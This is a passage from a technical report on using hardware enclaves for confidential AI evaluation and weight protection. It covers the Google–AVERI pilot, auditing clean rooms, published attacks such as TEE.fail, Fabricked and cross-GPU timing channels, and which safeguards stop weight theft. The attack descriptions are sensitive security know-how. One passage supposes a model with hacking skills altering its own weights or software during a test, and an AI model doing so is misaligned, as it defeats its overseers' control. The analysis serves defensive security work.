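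Both evaluations ran in Google Cloud's Confidential Space. The AVERI evaluation used a machine with an Intel TDX processor and one H100. Google sent the uncompressed weights into the enclave and ran the model with its own serving software. This software communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without using the network.

An evaluator who knows which hardware the enclave uses can estimate an upper limit on the model's size without breaking any protection. Unless the software kept part of the model in main memory, the weights must have fitted into the H100's 80 GB, which means at most 80 billion parameters at one byte each. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) note that developers can regard even the size of the weights as highly sensitive.

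MLCommons had already helped evaluate encrypted medical-imaging models in Confidential Space. The combination of one organisation's unpublished benchmark with another's commercial language model was new in 2026.

### How to approve code without reading all of it

Trask and colleagues start from the *Millionaires' Problem*, a classic cryptography puzzle, to protect two users of an enclave from each other as well as from the cloud provider. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can write a short program that compares the balances, outputs which is larger, and deletes both. They run it in an enclave, check the attestation report, and then send in their balances.

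This works because both parties can read the whole program. In an AI evaluation, each side may want to hide some of its code, because the developer's inference code reveals the model's architecture and the evaluator's code may reveal how it scores answers. But if Google hides part of its code, AVERI can't tell whether that part saves a copy of the prompts.

The proposed solution lets each side redact part of its code, provided that the redacted part uses only functions from an agreed list. A neural network's code consists largely of calls to basic operations, such as adding or multiplying matrices, from open-source libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. The operations aren't secret, but the way the developer combines them may be. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the redacted code calls only functions on the list, and the enclave attests to the result.

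Suppose, for illustration, that a developer wants to redact these three lines:

```
h = torch.matmul(x, w)
h = torch.relu(h)
torch.save(x, "/shared/log")
```

The first two lines do arithmetic and would pass. The third writes the model's input to a file, which someone outside the enclave might be able to read. All three use the same open-source library, so the approved list has to name individual functions rather than whole libraries. If the developer deletes the third line, the evaluator learns that the hidden code does only permitted arithmetic, but not which operations it performs or in what order.

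The evaluator can redact code in the same way, but probably needs a stricter list. Evaluation code produces the results that leave the enclave, so it could copy weights into them without opening a network connection. Trask and colleagues therefore require that the evaluator's functions contain no network calls and no ways of leaking the developer's intellectual property. They don't explain how to decide whether a function meets the second condition.

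The rest of the procedure resembles that of the 2024 pilot. Both sides check the attestation, upload their code and assets, approve what the other has submitted, and agree on who receives the results. The side that starts and pays for the enclave can switch it off but has no other special privilege.

### What Google and AVERI left undone

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did not fully meet these conditions. It relies on some proprietary Google implementations of model layers, and replacing them with open-source versions was too large an engineering task for the project. As a result, some of the code could not be inspected or put through the allow-list check. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

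Trask and colleagues acknowledge two other gaps. Outsiders could not reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, and Google's services both signed and verified the attestation report. Evaluators therefore had to trust Google on several points to confirm what the enclave was running.

The paper gives no scores, timings or throughput. It may omit the scores because MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing unofficial results from any part of the benchmark, but that doesn't explain the missing timings. The paper's figure of less than 5% overhead for confidential mode comes from a 2023 NVIDIA post, not from a measurement on Gemini.

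Trask and colleagues also cite the 2024 pilot as evidence that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. This is plausible, but the 2026 pilot would have been a much better test because it involved real lawyers, real secrets and a security team with something at stake. A record of how many weeks each step took in that pilot would have been more informative than the 28-minute figure from 2024.

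Everyone who has described the pilot in detail had a stake in it. Half of the paper's 30 authors work at Google, and OpenMined lists Google among its early funders. AVERI also has reasons to want the method to succeed. Miles Brundage of AVERI co-wrote the paper on the pilot, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders lack reliable ways to check developers' safety claims. These interests don't make the account wrong, and the participants themselves reported the gaps above, but no independent team has tried to extract the prompts or the weights from this setup.

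### How mutual was the secrecy?

Isaac and colleagues state that the evaluator cannot see Gemini's weights and Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The two halves of this claim rest on different protections, mainly because Google had so many roles:

| Role in the 2026 pilot | Who had it |
| --- | --- |
| Owner of the weights | Google |
| Author of the code that ran the model | Google |
| Operator of the cloud | Google |
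| Supplier of the enclave's operating system | Google |
| Signer and verifier of the attestation | Google |
| Supplier of the approval software | OpenMined |
| Makers of the processors | Intel and NVIDIA |

For prompts, Trask and colleagues see collusion between the cloud provider and a chip maker as the main danger. Their argument is reasonable when the host tries to read the enclave's memory from outside.

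However, the argument doesn't cover software inside the enclave, which has to read the prompts to answer them. Google supplied the operating system and the uninspected parts of the model code. If either had contained a hidden way to copy the prompts out, Google could have obtained them without help from Intel or NVIDIA. Nothing suggests that Google did this, but the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent, even though they were trying to hide the prompts from it.

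Meta faces the same conflict with WhatsApp's AI features, which run in enclaves designed to hide users' messages from Meta. Trail of Bits audited the system and found 28 issues, eight of them high severity, according to *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

The pilot still gave evaluators more protection than a contract does. With an ordinary interface, prompts can accidentally end up in a routine log and later in training data. Prompts could have leaked from the enclave only if someone at Google had written code to copy them out, or if a bug had bypassed the restrictions on the enclave's connections. The method therefore protects well against accidental contamination, which is a large part of the problem, but less well against a developer determined to cheat.

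Memory encryption added little protection for the weights. It keeps the host from reading them, but the host was Google, which already had them. Google needed to keep the weights from the evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's institute, which had no access to the server's memory chips or hypervisor. It could have done that about as well on an ordinary server with remote login turned off.

What protected the weights was control over the code and its output. Google could review the evaluation code before approving it, and the evaluators received answers rather than a copy of the model. The amount of output limits how much even malicious code could smuggle out. Suppose an evaluator takes away 12,000 answers of 500 tokens each, and each token can carry about two bytes of hidden data:

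$$12{,}000 \times 500 \times 2 = 12 \text{ million bytes}$$

A program that could return a file of any size could copy 40 GB of weights in one evaluation. At 12 MB per evaluation, copying them would take more than 3,300 evaluations, even if every token carried stolen data and nobody noticed that the answers were gibberish.

The 2024 pilot separated the roles better. Microsoft hosted the enclave but owned neither the model nor the questions, so memory encryption protected both sides from a third party. Google could give the evaluators much stronger evidence by repeating its evaluation on another company's cloud, but it would then have to trust a competitor's data centre with Gemini's weights. Enclaves are built for this situation, and a developer that accepted it would show considerable confidence in them.

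A neutral organisation could also run the test without an enclave. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a service in which some participants submit datasets, others submit models, and NIST tests the models in a closed environment. NIST promises not to let anyone train on the data. This avoids most of the code review between the two sides, but both have to trust NIST with their secrets. In a separate project with OpenMined, NIST plans to run evaluations through PySyft, the software used in the enclave method, and use what it learns to develop voluntary standards.

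### What the participants plan next

Trask and colleagues say future work will revisit the gaps in the 2026 setup. They also want to run larger models on clusters of H100s and B200s, and to add deferred execution. Confidential Space would first have to support more than one GPU per enclave, and the timing leaks that the 2024 team warned about would become a practical concern.

For the approvers, the long-term goal is still an indicator like the browser's lock icon, but that may be harder to achieve here than on the web. Software can confirm that a browser's connection is secure by following fixed rules. An evaluator also needs to know whether the approved code does anything harmful with the evaluator's questions, which requires either a person to read the code or an allow-list that covers all of it.

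Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help test models with advanced hacking skills. If a model tried to alter its own weights or the software around it, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But ordinary attestation measures software only as it loads, so the enclave would also need a mechanism that keeps measuring the software during the test and can withstand the model's attack.

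### How much evaluators can see

Even a perfect version of the 2026 pilot would have given the evaluators fairly shallow access to Gemini. The RUSI study sorts access into three levels, condensed here:

| Level | What the evaluator gets |
| --- | --- |
| Black-box | Answers to prompts, and basic documentation |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens; the ability to fine-tune the model; fuller documentation |
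| White-box | The weights, architecture, internal calculations and training data, with full documentation |

AVERI and Singapore's institute had black-box access similar to a paying customer's, but with better protection for their questions. Hurel and colleagues consider this level of access adequate for basic checks and for finding some vulnerabilities. But evaluators can try only a limited number of prompts, and without knowing how a model works, they may misjudge why it gave a particular answer.

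The study draws on 39 experts from AI developers, evaluators, government and other organisations, most of them through three workshops in late 2025. Google supported the project. It concerns evaluation companies and independent researchers rather than regulators, and lists seven security risks that come with their access:

- model theft
- reconstruction of a model from knowledge of how its developer built it
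- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safety controls
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after the evaluation ends

An enclave can help with several of these risks. The evaluator never receives a copy of the model that it could lose, and the evaluator's access ends when the enclave shuts down. But RUSI's definition of model theft includes distillation, in which someone trains a new model on large numbers of another model's answers. An enclave that delivers answers to the evaluator doesn't prevent that. Hurel and colleagues caution more generally that access that seems low-risk can still be a step towards a serious attack.

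Their main finding was the lack of a widely accepted framework for matching each kind of evaluation to the access it needs and the risks involved. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "sufficient access", including to a model's internals where appropriate, but doesn't define "sufficient". Some developers have allowed almost no outside access to their unreleased models. Each new pair of organisations therefore has to negotiate its own terms, which takes much longer than the half-hour call in 2024.

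The study proposes common terms for levels of access, shared security standards, and a regular process for updating both. It also classifies safeguards as technical, procedural or contractual and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. An enclave would be only one of the technical safeguards. Agreeing on the other safeguards could save more time than faster enclave software, because lawyers and security teams would no longer start from scratch each time.

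Evaluators also negotiate from a weak position. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). But without uniform rules, NPR reports, outside evaluators still have less power than the companies they assess and possible conflicts of interest with them. They may therefore find it hard to withdraw when a developer says that part of its code can't be inspected. AVERI reasonably accepted such a gap in a pilot, but rules for routine audits would need to specify which gaps are acceptable.

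### Clean rooms for looking inside a model

McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work for Tinfoil, the enclave host, propose using enclaves to give auditors deeper access. In this arrangement, which they call a *verifiable clean room*, the auditor brings a test and the developer brings its weights and serving code. Both agree on the computation, and attestation shows each of them what ran.

Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, designed such a system and tested part of it on Tinfoil's service. In its design, the auditor can record a model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. The auditor can also change them to see how the answer changes, or examine which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token. A separate software layer controls what leaves the enclave.

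The test used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies out activations as each layer runs. Pour Demain ran it with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200s. Confidential mode made the work take 33% longer with the tool attached, but only 7% longer without it. Another set of timings separates the causes:

| Setup | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Increase in time |
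| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard vLLM with CUDA graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| CUDA graphs off, without vllm-lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| CUDA graphs off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The tool has to turn off CUDA graphs because replaying a recorded sequence skips the code that copies the activations. Most of the increase comes from turning off the graphs rather than from the copying. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning them off only for the layers under study, which nobody had yet tried with vllm-lens. Even in normal mode, the tool makes the model about 3.5 times slower. An auditor who can tolerate that is unlikely to be deterred by an enclave's additional overhead.

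Deeper access makes output controls more important and harder to design. A model with 80 layers, each producing 6,000 two-byte numbers per token, generates 960,000 bytes of activations per token, compared with about two bytes for the token itself. An auditor who took away all the activations from 12,000 answers of 500 tokens would have nearly 6 TB of data, far more than the weights of most models. Although activations aren't weights, that many could reveal a lot about the model.

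The auditor could instead analyse the activations inside the enclave and take away only a summary, such as how often a particular pattern appeared before a false answer. This works better for tests planned in advance than for exploratory research, where the auditor often doesn't know what to look for before seeing the data and would need another round of approval for each new idea.

McCann-Sayles and Verma add that a clean room lets auditors know they are testing the correct weights. The enclave can compute a hash of the weights it loads and include it in the signed results, which would show which file the auditor tested. The hash wouldn't show that the developer gives the public the same file, or uses it with the same filters and instructions. The developer would have to run its public service in enclaves too, and let outsiders compare the hashes, to establish that.

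## Attacks on enclaves and what their makers leave unprotected

The key services, pilots and clean rooms described so far all assume that a valid attestation report comes from a real enclave. On 28 October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm van Schaik LLC disclosed an attack that breaks this assumption. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe how they recorded the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the key that vouches for the server's attestation reports. They then signed reports for software that wasn't in an enclave at all. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave.)

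### Why the memory encryption leaks

TEE.fail exploits the lack of a fresh nonce in the memory encryption of confidential virtual machines. Intel uses AES-XTS, which encrypts a 16-byte block $P$ as

$$C = E_K(P \oplus T) \oplus T$$

where $T$ is a mask that the processor derives from the block's address. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Suppose a program keeps a yes-or-no answer at one address, and someone watching the memory sees the ciphertexts A, A, B, A. The observer can't decrypt them, but knows that the first, second and fourth answers match. Learning any one answer reveals the rest.

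Signing software is especially exposed because it often looks up values in a small table, in an order that depends on a secret number. An observer who can recognise each table entry by its ciphertext can work out the number, and from it the signing key. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key by observing a single signing operation.

Model weights are a much harder target. A block of 16 one-byte weights has up to $2^{128}$ possible values and rarely repeats, so an observer can't build a useful dictionary of ciphertexts. The danger is that an attacker recovers the keys that protect the weights.

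Intel's earlier enclaves for PCs had stronger memory encryption, which also detected tampering and the replay of old data, but it covered at most 512 MB. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up these guarantees on servers to extend encryption to as much as 1 TB of memory, about what the trillion-parameter model needs while it loads.

### What the attack needs and what it extracted

The attacker fits an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket and copies the signals to recording equipment. The researchers built theirs for under 1,000 dollars with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about 170,000 dollars. The attacker must also control the host's operating system, so a technician with physical access but no administrator rights couldn't carry out the attack alone.

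Accounts differ on how long the attack takes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses enclaves, gives about 15 minutes. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a news report that gives three minutes. Either would fit into a maintenance visit, though the server would presumably have to be off while someone fitted the board, and its owner might notice the outage.

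The results differed by manufacturer:

| Hardware | What the researchers obtained | What it allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intel TDX, and SGX (Intel's enclaves for single programs) | The key that certifies the machine's attestation reports | Signing a report for any software, on any computer |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A signing key belonging to software inside a confidential virtual machine | Impersonating that software |
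| NVIDIA confidential mode | No key; they used a genuine report from another computer | Passing the GPU check without protecting the workload |

The Intel machines had the latest updates and Intel's highest trust rating. The AMD machine used a Zen 5 processor with *ciphertext hiding*, a newer feature that stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory but doesn't stop a probe on the memory bus. The signing software on that machine was also "constant-time" code, written so that its timing doesn't depend on the secret.

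### Why an attestation key is worth more than one secret

A thief with a stolen Intel certification key can forge a report that lists the owner's approved measurements, the latest firmware and the thief's own public key. The report passes the key service's checks. The HSM then unwraps the data key, and the key service encrypts it with the thief's public key, so the thief can decrypt the trillion-parameter model on an ordinary computer. The thief still needs a copy of the encrypted weights and any login that the key service requires.

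If the owner's policy accepts any genuine Intel processor, the thief doesn't need physical access to the owner's servers, because a key extracted from a second-hand server is equally valid. The thief's request would appear in the owner's logs as another successful request. The stolen key would also work against other developers with similar policies until Intel learned of the theft and revoked the key's certificate.

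Chuang and colleagues also showed that protecting the attestation key wouldn't be enough. Secret, a blockchain network for private contracts, shares one master key among all its validators. The researchers read one node's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without attacking Intel's attestation software. A fleet of GPU servers that shares a single data key has much the same weakness. An attacker who extracted the private key that one enclave uses to decrypt the data key could decrypt every copy of the model.

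### Borrowing another machine's GPU report

TEE.fail didn't extract the key that signs the GPU's attestation report, but the researchers could present an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own because the report doesn't tie the GPU to a particular virtual machine. A verifier can therefore confirm that a genuine GPU in confidential mode answered, but not that this GPU will run the model.

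The researchers tested this on dstack, Phala's software for running applications in enclaves. They ran two programs without enclave protection, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a chat interface for language models, and both passed NVIDIA's check.

CENSUS's method of linking the two reports through a TLS certificate works only if the CPU's report is genuine. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes the researchers as saying that NVIDIA's system uses the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor, so forging the CPU's report also defeats the GPU's. Including the virtual machine's identity in the GPU report would stop the simplest way of borrowing one, but an attacker with a forged CPU report could still attach a real GPU and copy the weights from main memory before they reached it.

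Weak attestation is common in research designs too. Wang and colleagues found that most of the accelerator enclaves they surveyed lacked features needed for reliable attestation.

Two attacks from September 2025 used similar hardware on servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap, by some of the same researchers, recorded encrypted traffic and extracted an SGX attestation key in under 45 minutes. Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirected memory addresses. According to Intel, this gave them arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory.

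### "Out of scope"

The chip makers didn't dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel has indicated that microcode, the updatable code inside a processor, can't change how the memory encryption works, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware.

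AMD may still fix an attack outside its threat model when it can do so in firmware. In December 2025 it released fixes for another physical attack, on its security processor's firmware, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* acknowledges that this attack was also outside the threat model.

Schneier replies to the makers that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Customers buy enclaves because they don't want to trust the company running the machine, whose staff can open the case. The Battering RAM researchers told SecurityWeek that likely attackers include rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians, law enforcement and anyone who can tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping.

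Both sides have a point, but they are thinking of different customers. Chuang and colleagues observe that makers design server enclaves for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security. TEE.fail was devastating for the many blockchain networks that let anyone with a valid report join from anywhere. An AI developer renting from a large cloud provider is in a better position. The Ritual employee describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's sites, and argues that a probe attack there would be "loud" because several people would have to know about it. A secret government order to the provider would be harder to notice.

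The Ritual post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's attestation until 2025, as saying that removing the host from the trust boundary is a bad goal and that the real use of enclaves is to make compelled disclosure of customers' data too expensive. This narrower purpose still has some value for model weights, but it falls far short of guaranteeing that the operator can't see the model.

Unlike an HSM, a server has no mesh to detect an intruder. Its memory sockets are easy to reach so that technicians can replace faulty modules.

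### Proving where a machine stands

If enclaves can't withstand physical attacks, the owner needs evidence that the machine is somewhere safe. Ordinary attestation doesn't provide this. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, in *Mind the Gap*, point out that it certifies what code is running but not where, and they use the term *proof of cloud* for a cryptographic proof that a machine belongs to a known data-centre operator. (Both work for Flashbots, which developed one of the two methods they compare.)

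Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsement, works like this:

1. When the provider installs a server, the machine generates an identifier. The provider signs a statement that this identifier is in its inventory.
2. The hardware includes the identifier in every attestation report.
3. The verifier accepts the report only if a provider it trusts has endorsed that identifier.

A report from the garage server would contain an identifier that no provider had endorsed. Resetting a machine to its factory state gives it a new identifier, so its old endorsements no longer apply.

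Flashbots' method, Data Center Execution Assurance, compares the enclave's measurements with those from a separate security chip that belongs to the infrastructure's owner. It can also check the hypervisor, which Intel's method doesn't do, but it takes more work to integrate. A third effort, the Proof of Cloud alliance, sends human witnesses to confirm that a particular provider controls particular machines, which doesn't scale well.

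Intel had published its specification but not yet shipped the tools when the Ritual employee compared providers in the first half of 2026:

| Service | Proof of who holds the machine | Limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Azure confidential virtual machines | A certificate chain from Microsoft | The hardware's own report measures Microsoft's software layer, not the customer's system |
| AWS | AWS's signature on every report | The owner relies on AWS for everything |
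| Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines | None | Google's firmware, run elsewhere, gives a report that looks the same |
| Google's Confidential Space | A token signed by Google | Runs only containers |
| OVH and OpenMetal (smaller hosts) | None | Same problem as any server outside a known site |

Google was reportedly developing its own way to tie attestation reports to its machines. AMD's SEV-SNP had no announced counterpart to Intel's scheme.

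Owners can also list the individual processors that may receive the key. A developer with 1,000 servers would then have to worry about only those machines rather than every TDX server ever sold. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting location checks, lists of approved processors, or both.

Location checks don't protect against someone who works at the proven location. They also depend on the provider's records. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest operator could remove an endorsed machine from the building, and it would keep passing the check until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory. Proof of cloud doesn't help a developer who mainly fears the cloud provider, because it confirms only that the provider has the machine.

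### What a malicious host can do without touching the hardware

Some attacks need only control of the host's software, a threat the makers do promise to defend against. The most serious recent one for model weights is Fabricked, on AMD processors. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) misconfigured the network that carries memory traffic inside the processor, which caused AMD's security processor to set up the protections incorrectly. They could then read and write anywhere in a victim's memory and forge attestation reports. The attack works every time and needs neither physical access nor any code in the victim's virtual machine, according to *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* in Tom's Hardware.

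That would be enough to steal a model. The decrypted weights pass through the virtual machine's main memory on their way to the GPU, and the attacker could read them there. After that, an attacker who can rewrite the virtual machine's memory could take over the driver and use it to copy the weights back from the GPU.

*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, attacks AMD's enclaves from the host by altering the stack pointer, the register that marks a program's place in its working memory. This lets the attacker interfere with software inside the virtual machine.

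BadAML (2025) abuses the hardware description that a host gives each virtual machine when it starts. The description contains small programs that the virtual machine's kernel runs with access to all of the machine's memory, including the encrypted part. Edgeless Systems, an enclave-software company, reproduced the attack on an AMD server. Intel's TDX can record this description in RTMR0, the register that CENSUS found hard to predict. The Ritual post says Google publishes no signed reference values for the description, so a customer has nothing to compare it with. An owner who leaves RTMR0 out of the policy because its value is inconvenient to check would miss this attack.

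Makers can often block software attacks with new firmware, but not attacks that probe the memory bus. The owner can then require the new version before releasing the data key. This helps only after someone has found the flaw, and until then forged attestation reports look genuine.

### Side channels

A side channel reveals information through a system's behaviour, such as its timing or the addresses it reads, while the data itself stays encrypted. HyperTheft (2024) is the best-known example involving weights. It attacked a neural network running in a CPU enclave where the host could read the ciphertext, and used changes in that ciphertext to produce weights that behaved much like the network's own.

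HyperTheft is now mostly of historical interest for large models. On Zen 5 processors, ciphertext hiding stops the host from collecting the data the attack uses, although an attacker with a bus probe can still collect it. A model in a GPU enclave also does its arithmetic in GPU memory, which the firewall stops the host from reading, even in encrypted form.

Hosts can still learn a good deal from memory access patterns. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a study in which a malicious host inferred sensitive data from confidential virtual machines, and leaves the remedy to the software inside the enclave. AMD's *SNPeek* likewise puts a toolkit for such attacks outside AMD's threat model. These attacks threaten prompts more than weights, because matrix multiplication reads the same addresses whatever numbers the matrix contains, whereas software that splits text into tokens may read different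 addresses for different words. The leaks that Gu and colleagues found on the H100 also concern activity rather than weights.

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack by another customer on the same server rather than by the host. The attacker rents one GPU while the victim runs a language model on another. The attacker repeatedly times reads of its own data in the server's main memory. These reads slow down slightly when the victim's GPU writes to that memory, so the attacker can tell how long each answer took to generate.

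When the attacker could separate one request from the next, the estimated and true answer lengths had a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 means their orders match perfectly. The correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when models ended their answers naturally. With the three larger models, the whole attack worked in six of nine attempts. The attacker could also detect refusals for some models, because refusals are often short. Mistral-7B showed no such signal because it answered nearly all the forbidden questions at full length.

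None of this recovers weights, and Song and colleagues report no test with confidential mode on. The attack might fail in that mode, because current GPU enclaves send their data through bounce buffers, and transfers through an ordinary bounce buffer produced no signal in one of the controls. An encrypted bounce buffer may behave differently, however. If TDISP eventually removes the buffers, someone should repeat the test, since direct transfers did leak.

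The attack also needs sustained traffic from the victim's GPU to main memory, at around 2 GB a second or more. The researchers produced this traffic by keeping part of the model in main memory. A standard vLLM server that moved only its key-value cache there didn't leak in any of four setups. Reading weights from main memory into the GPU barely affected the attacker's timings.

The same channel could matter to weights if malicious code were already inside the enclave. Two cooperating programs on separate GPUs exchanged 20 bits a second almost without error. At that rate, a 256-bit data key would take

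$$\frac{256}{20} \approx 13 \text{ seconds}$$

while the 1 TB model itself would take about 12,700 years. An output filter that stops large transfers wouldn't notice the key leaving. Song and colleagues found that putting the two customers on separate memory controllers nearly eliminates the channel. A model that occupies all eight GPUs of a server has no neighbours to worry about.

### Shielding only part of a model

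Many chips have no confidential mode, and some developers want to install models on customers' own hardware. Researchers have therefore proposed keeping a small part of the work in a CPU enclave and giving the rest to an ordinary GPU. The owner first scrambles the weights, for example by shuffling their order, and keeps the information needed to unscramble them only in the enclave.

For each protected step, the enclave adds a random mask $m$ to its data $a$ before sending it to the GPU, which multiplies by the weights $W$:

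$$(a + m)W = aW + mW$$

The enclave subtracts $mW$ to get the correct result, and the GPU never receives $a$ itself. The enclave also shuffles the data to match the scrambled weights, a step the formula omits. Computing $mW$ takes as much work as computing $aW$, so using a fresh mask each time would require the enclave to do as much computation as it hands to the GPU.

Designers avoid this by preparing a few masks $m_1, \ldots, m_K$ in advance, along with their products with $W$. Each new mask is a random mixture of them:

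$$m = \alpha_1 m_1 + \cdots + \alpha_K m_K$$

The enclave can then get $mW$ by mixing the stored products in the same proportions, which takes little computation. But the masks are no longer truly random. With ten prepared masks, every mask the enclave uses lies in the same ten-dimensional space, while the data has thousands of dimensions. An attacker who observes enough masked data can work out that space and use it to recover the secret shuffle.

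In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) used this attack on TransLinkGuard, a design of this type, and recovered one layer's secrets from the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3 in about six minutes. At that rate, recovering the secrets of all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The attack also scaled to models with 405 billion parameters. Unlike earlier attacks on partial shielding, it does not rely on statistics or a similar public model.

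Saini and colleagues assumed that the enclave itself was perfect, so their attack exploits a flaw in the protocol that patching the processor wouldn't fix. They also defeated a related method, in which the enclave mixes questions with known answers into the GPU's work to catch tampering. A GPU enclave holds the whole model and needs no masks, so it isn't vulnerable to this attack. An owner who wants to use an accelerator without a confidential mode should be wary of any scheme that promises similar protection by reusing prepared masks.

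### Which attacks would yield the weights

The attacks differ greatly in the access they need and in what a thief would get:

| Access needed | Attack | Would it yield the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote | A bug in the serving software inside the enclave | Yes, if the attacker takes control of that software |
| Remote, with a rented GPU on the same server | Cross-GPU timing | No, unless malicious code inside the enclave sends out the data key |
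| Control of the host | Fabricked or BadAML | Yes, from the virtual machine's memory |
| Control of the host | HyperTheft | An approximation, for networks running on a CPU |
| Control of the host | Attack on partial shielding | Yes, layer by layer |
| Control of the host | TDXRay or SNPeek | Probably not directly |
| Hands on the server that runs the model, and control of its host | Battering RAM | Yes, if the weights or their key are in the memory it exposes |
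| Hands on any machine that the release policy accepts, and control of its host | TEE.fail or WireTap | Indirectly, by obtaining the data key with a forged report |

These attacks take the weights before they reach the GPU, take over the software that controls the GPU, or obtain the data key. None of them reads GPU memory from outside. A bug in an HSM could also expose the data key without any attack on the enclave.

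## Which thefts each measure stops

A thief who has an easier route to the weights has no need to attack an enclave. Which routes stay open depends on how the owner combines encryption, HSMs and enclaves. Four combinations cover most of the choices:

- *Software key*: the owner encrypts the weights and keeps the keys in ordinary software on a server.
- *HSM*: an HSM holds the wrapping key and releases the data key to any server with the right login.
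- *Enclave with a software key*: the model runs in a GPU enclave, but a software key store sends the key to any machine with the right login.
- *Enclave with attested release*: the HSM releases the key only if the login comes with an acceptable attestation report.

Does each one stop the theft?

| Threat | Software key | HSM | Enclave with a software key | Enclave with attested release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
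| Stolen disk | If the key isn't on it | Yes | If the key isn't on it | Yes |
| Stolen cloud credentials | No | No | No | Unless they can change the policy |
| Malicious host administrator | No | No | Rarely | Yes, barring a flaw in the enclave |
| Flaw in the serving software | No | No | No | No |
| Insider who may approve keys or code | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Person with physical access | No | No | Partly | Partly |
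| Dishonest chip maker | No | No | No | No |
| Copying behaviour through the public interface | No | No | No | No |

A thief with stolen credentials can get data keys from either a software store or an HSM. With an administrator's login to a software store, the thief may also be able to copy the wrapping key and unwrap every data key it protects. An HSM releases only the data keys that the login may request, and only until the owner revokes the login. Attested release makes a server's login useless by itself, but an administrator's login may allow the thief to rewrite the release policy.

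A flaw in the serving software defeats all four combinations because that software needs the weights to run the model.

An HSM can require several officers to agree before anyone changes who may use a key. This doesn't stop theft by an engineer who writes the serving code, since that code receives the data key. With attested release, altered code has a new measurement, so someone must add that measurement to the policy before the code can receive the key. If the same engineer can do that, attested release adds only a log entry.

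Someone with physical access to an ordinary server can tap its memory and read the weights. If the weights are in an enclave, they also need control of the host and an attack like TEE.fail.

A dishonest chip maker could build a backdoor into any processor that handles plaintext, with or without an enclave. If the key is released on the basis of an attestation report, the maker could also forge that report to get the key. The owner is still no worse off than with an HSM alone, which would release the key to anyone with the login.

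### An intruder with administrator rights

Suppose a remote attacker gains administrator rights on a rented host that serves the trillion-parameter model. The attacker has no other logins.

With a *software key*, the attacker can read the data key from the server's memory and copy the decrypted weights from the GPUs. The key is easier to steal unnoticed than the weights, and it also decrypts any backup the owner encrypted with it.

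An *HSM* keeps the wrapping key off the server, but an attacker can still read the data key and the weights in memory, so the HSM doesn't stop the theft of the model on that server. It helps protect the developer's other models, provided the server's login doesn't give access to them, and its log shows which data keys the owner needs to replace.

With an *enclave and a software key*, main memory contains only ciphertext and the GPU's firewall blocks the host. An attacker can still steal the weights without breaking the enclave's protection, by copying the credential the enclave uses to log in to the key store. That credential is typically on the enclave's boot disk, which the host can read. The attacker then uses it on an ordinary computer to request the data key and decrypt a copy of the weights.

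With *attested release*, the same request fails because the ordinary computer can't produce a valid report. Starting an altered version of the enclave also fails, because its measurement doesn't match the approved one. Starting the approved version releases the key, but only to the enclave, so the attacker still needs a second weakness to get the weights, such as a bug in the serving software, a retired version that the policy still accepts, or a hardware flaw like Fabricked.

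### Limits on outbound data

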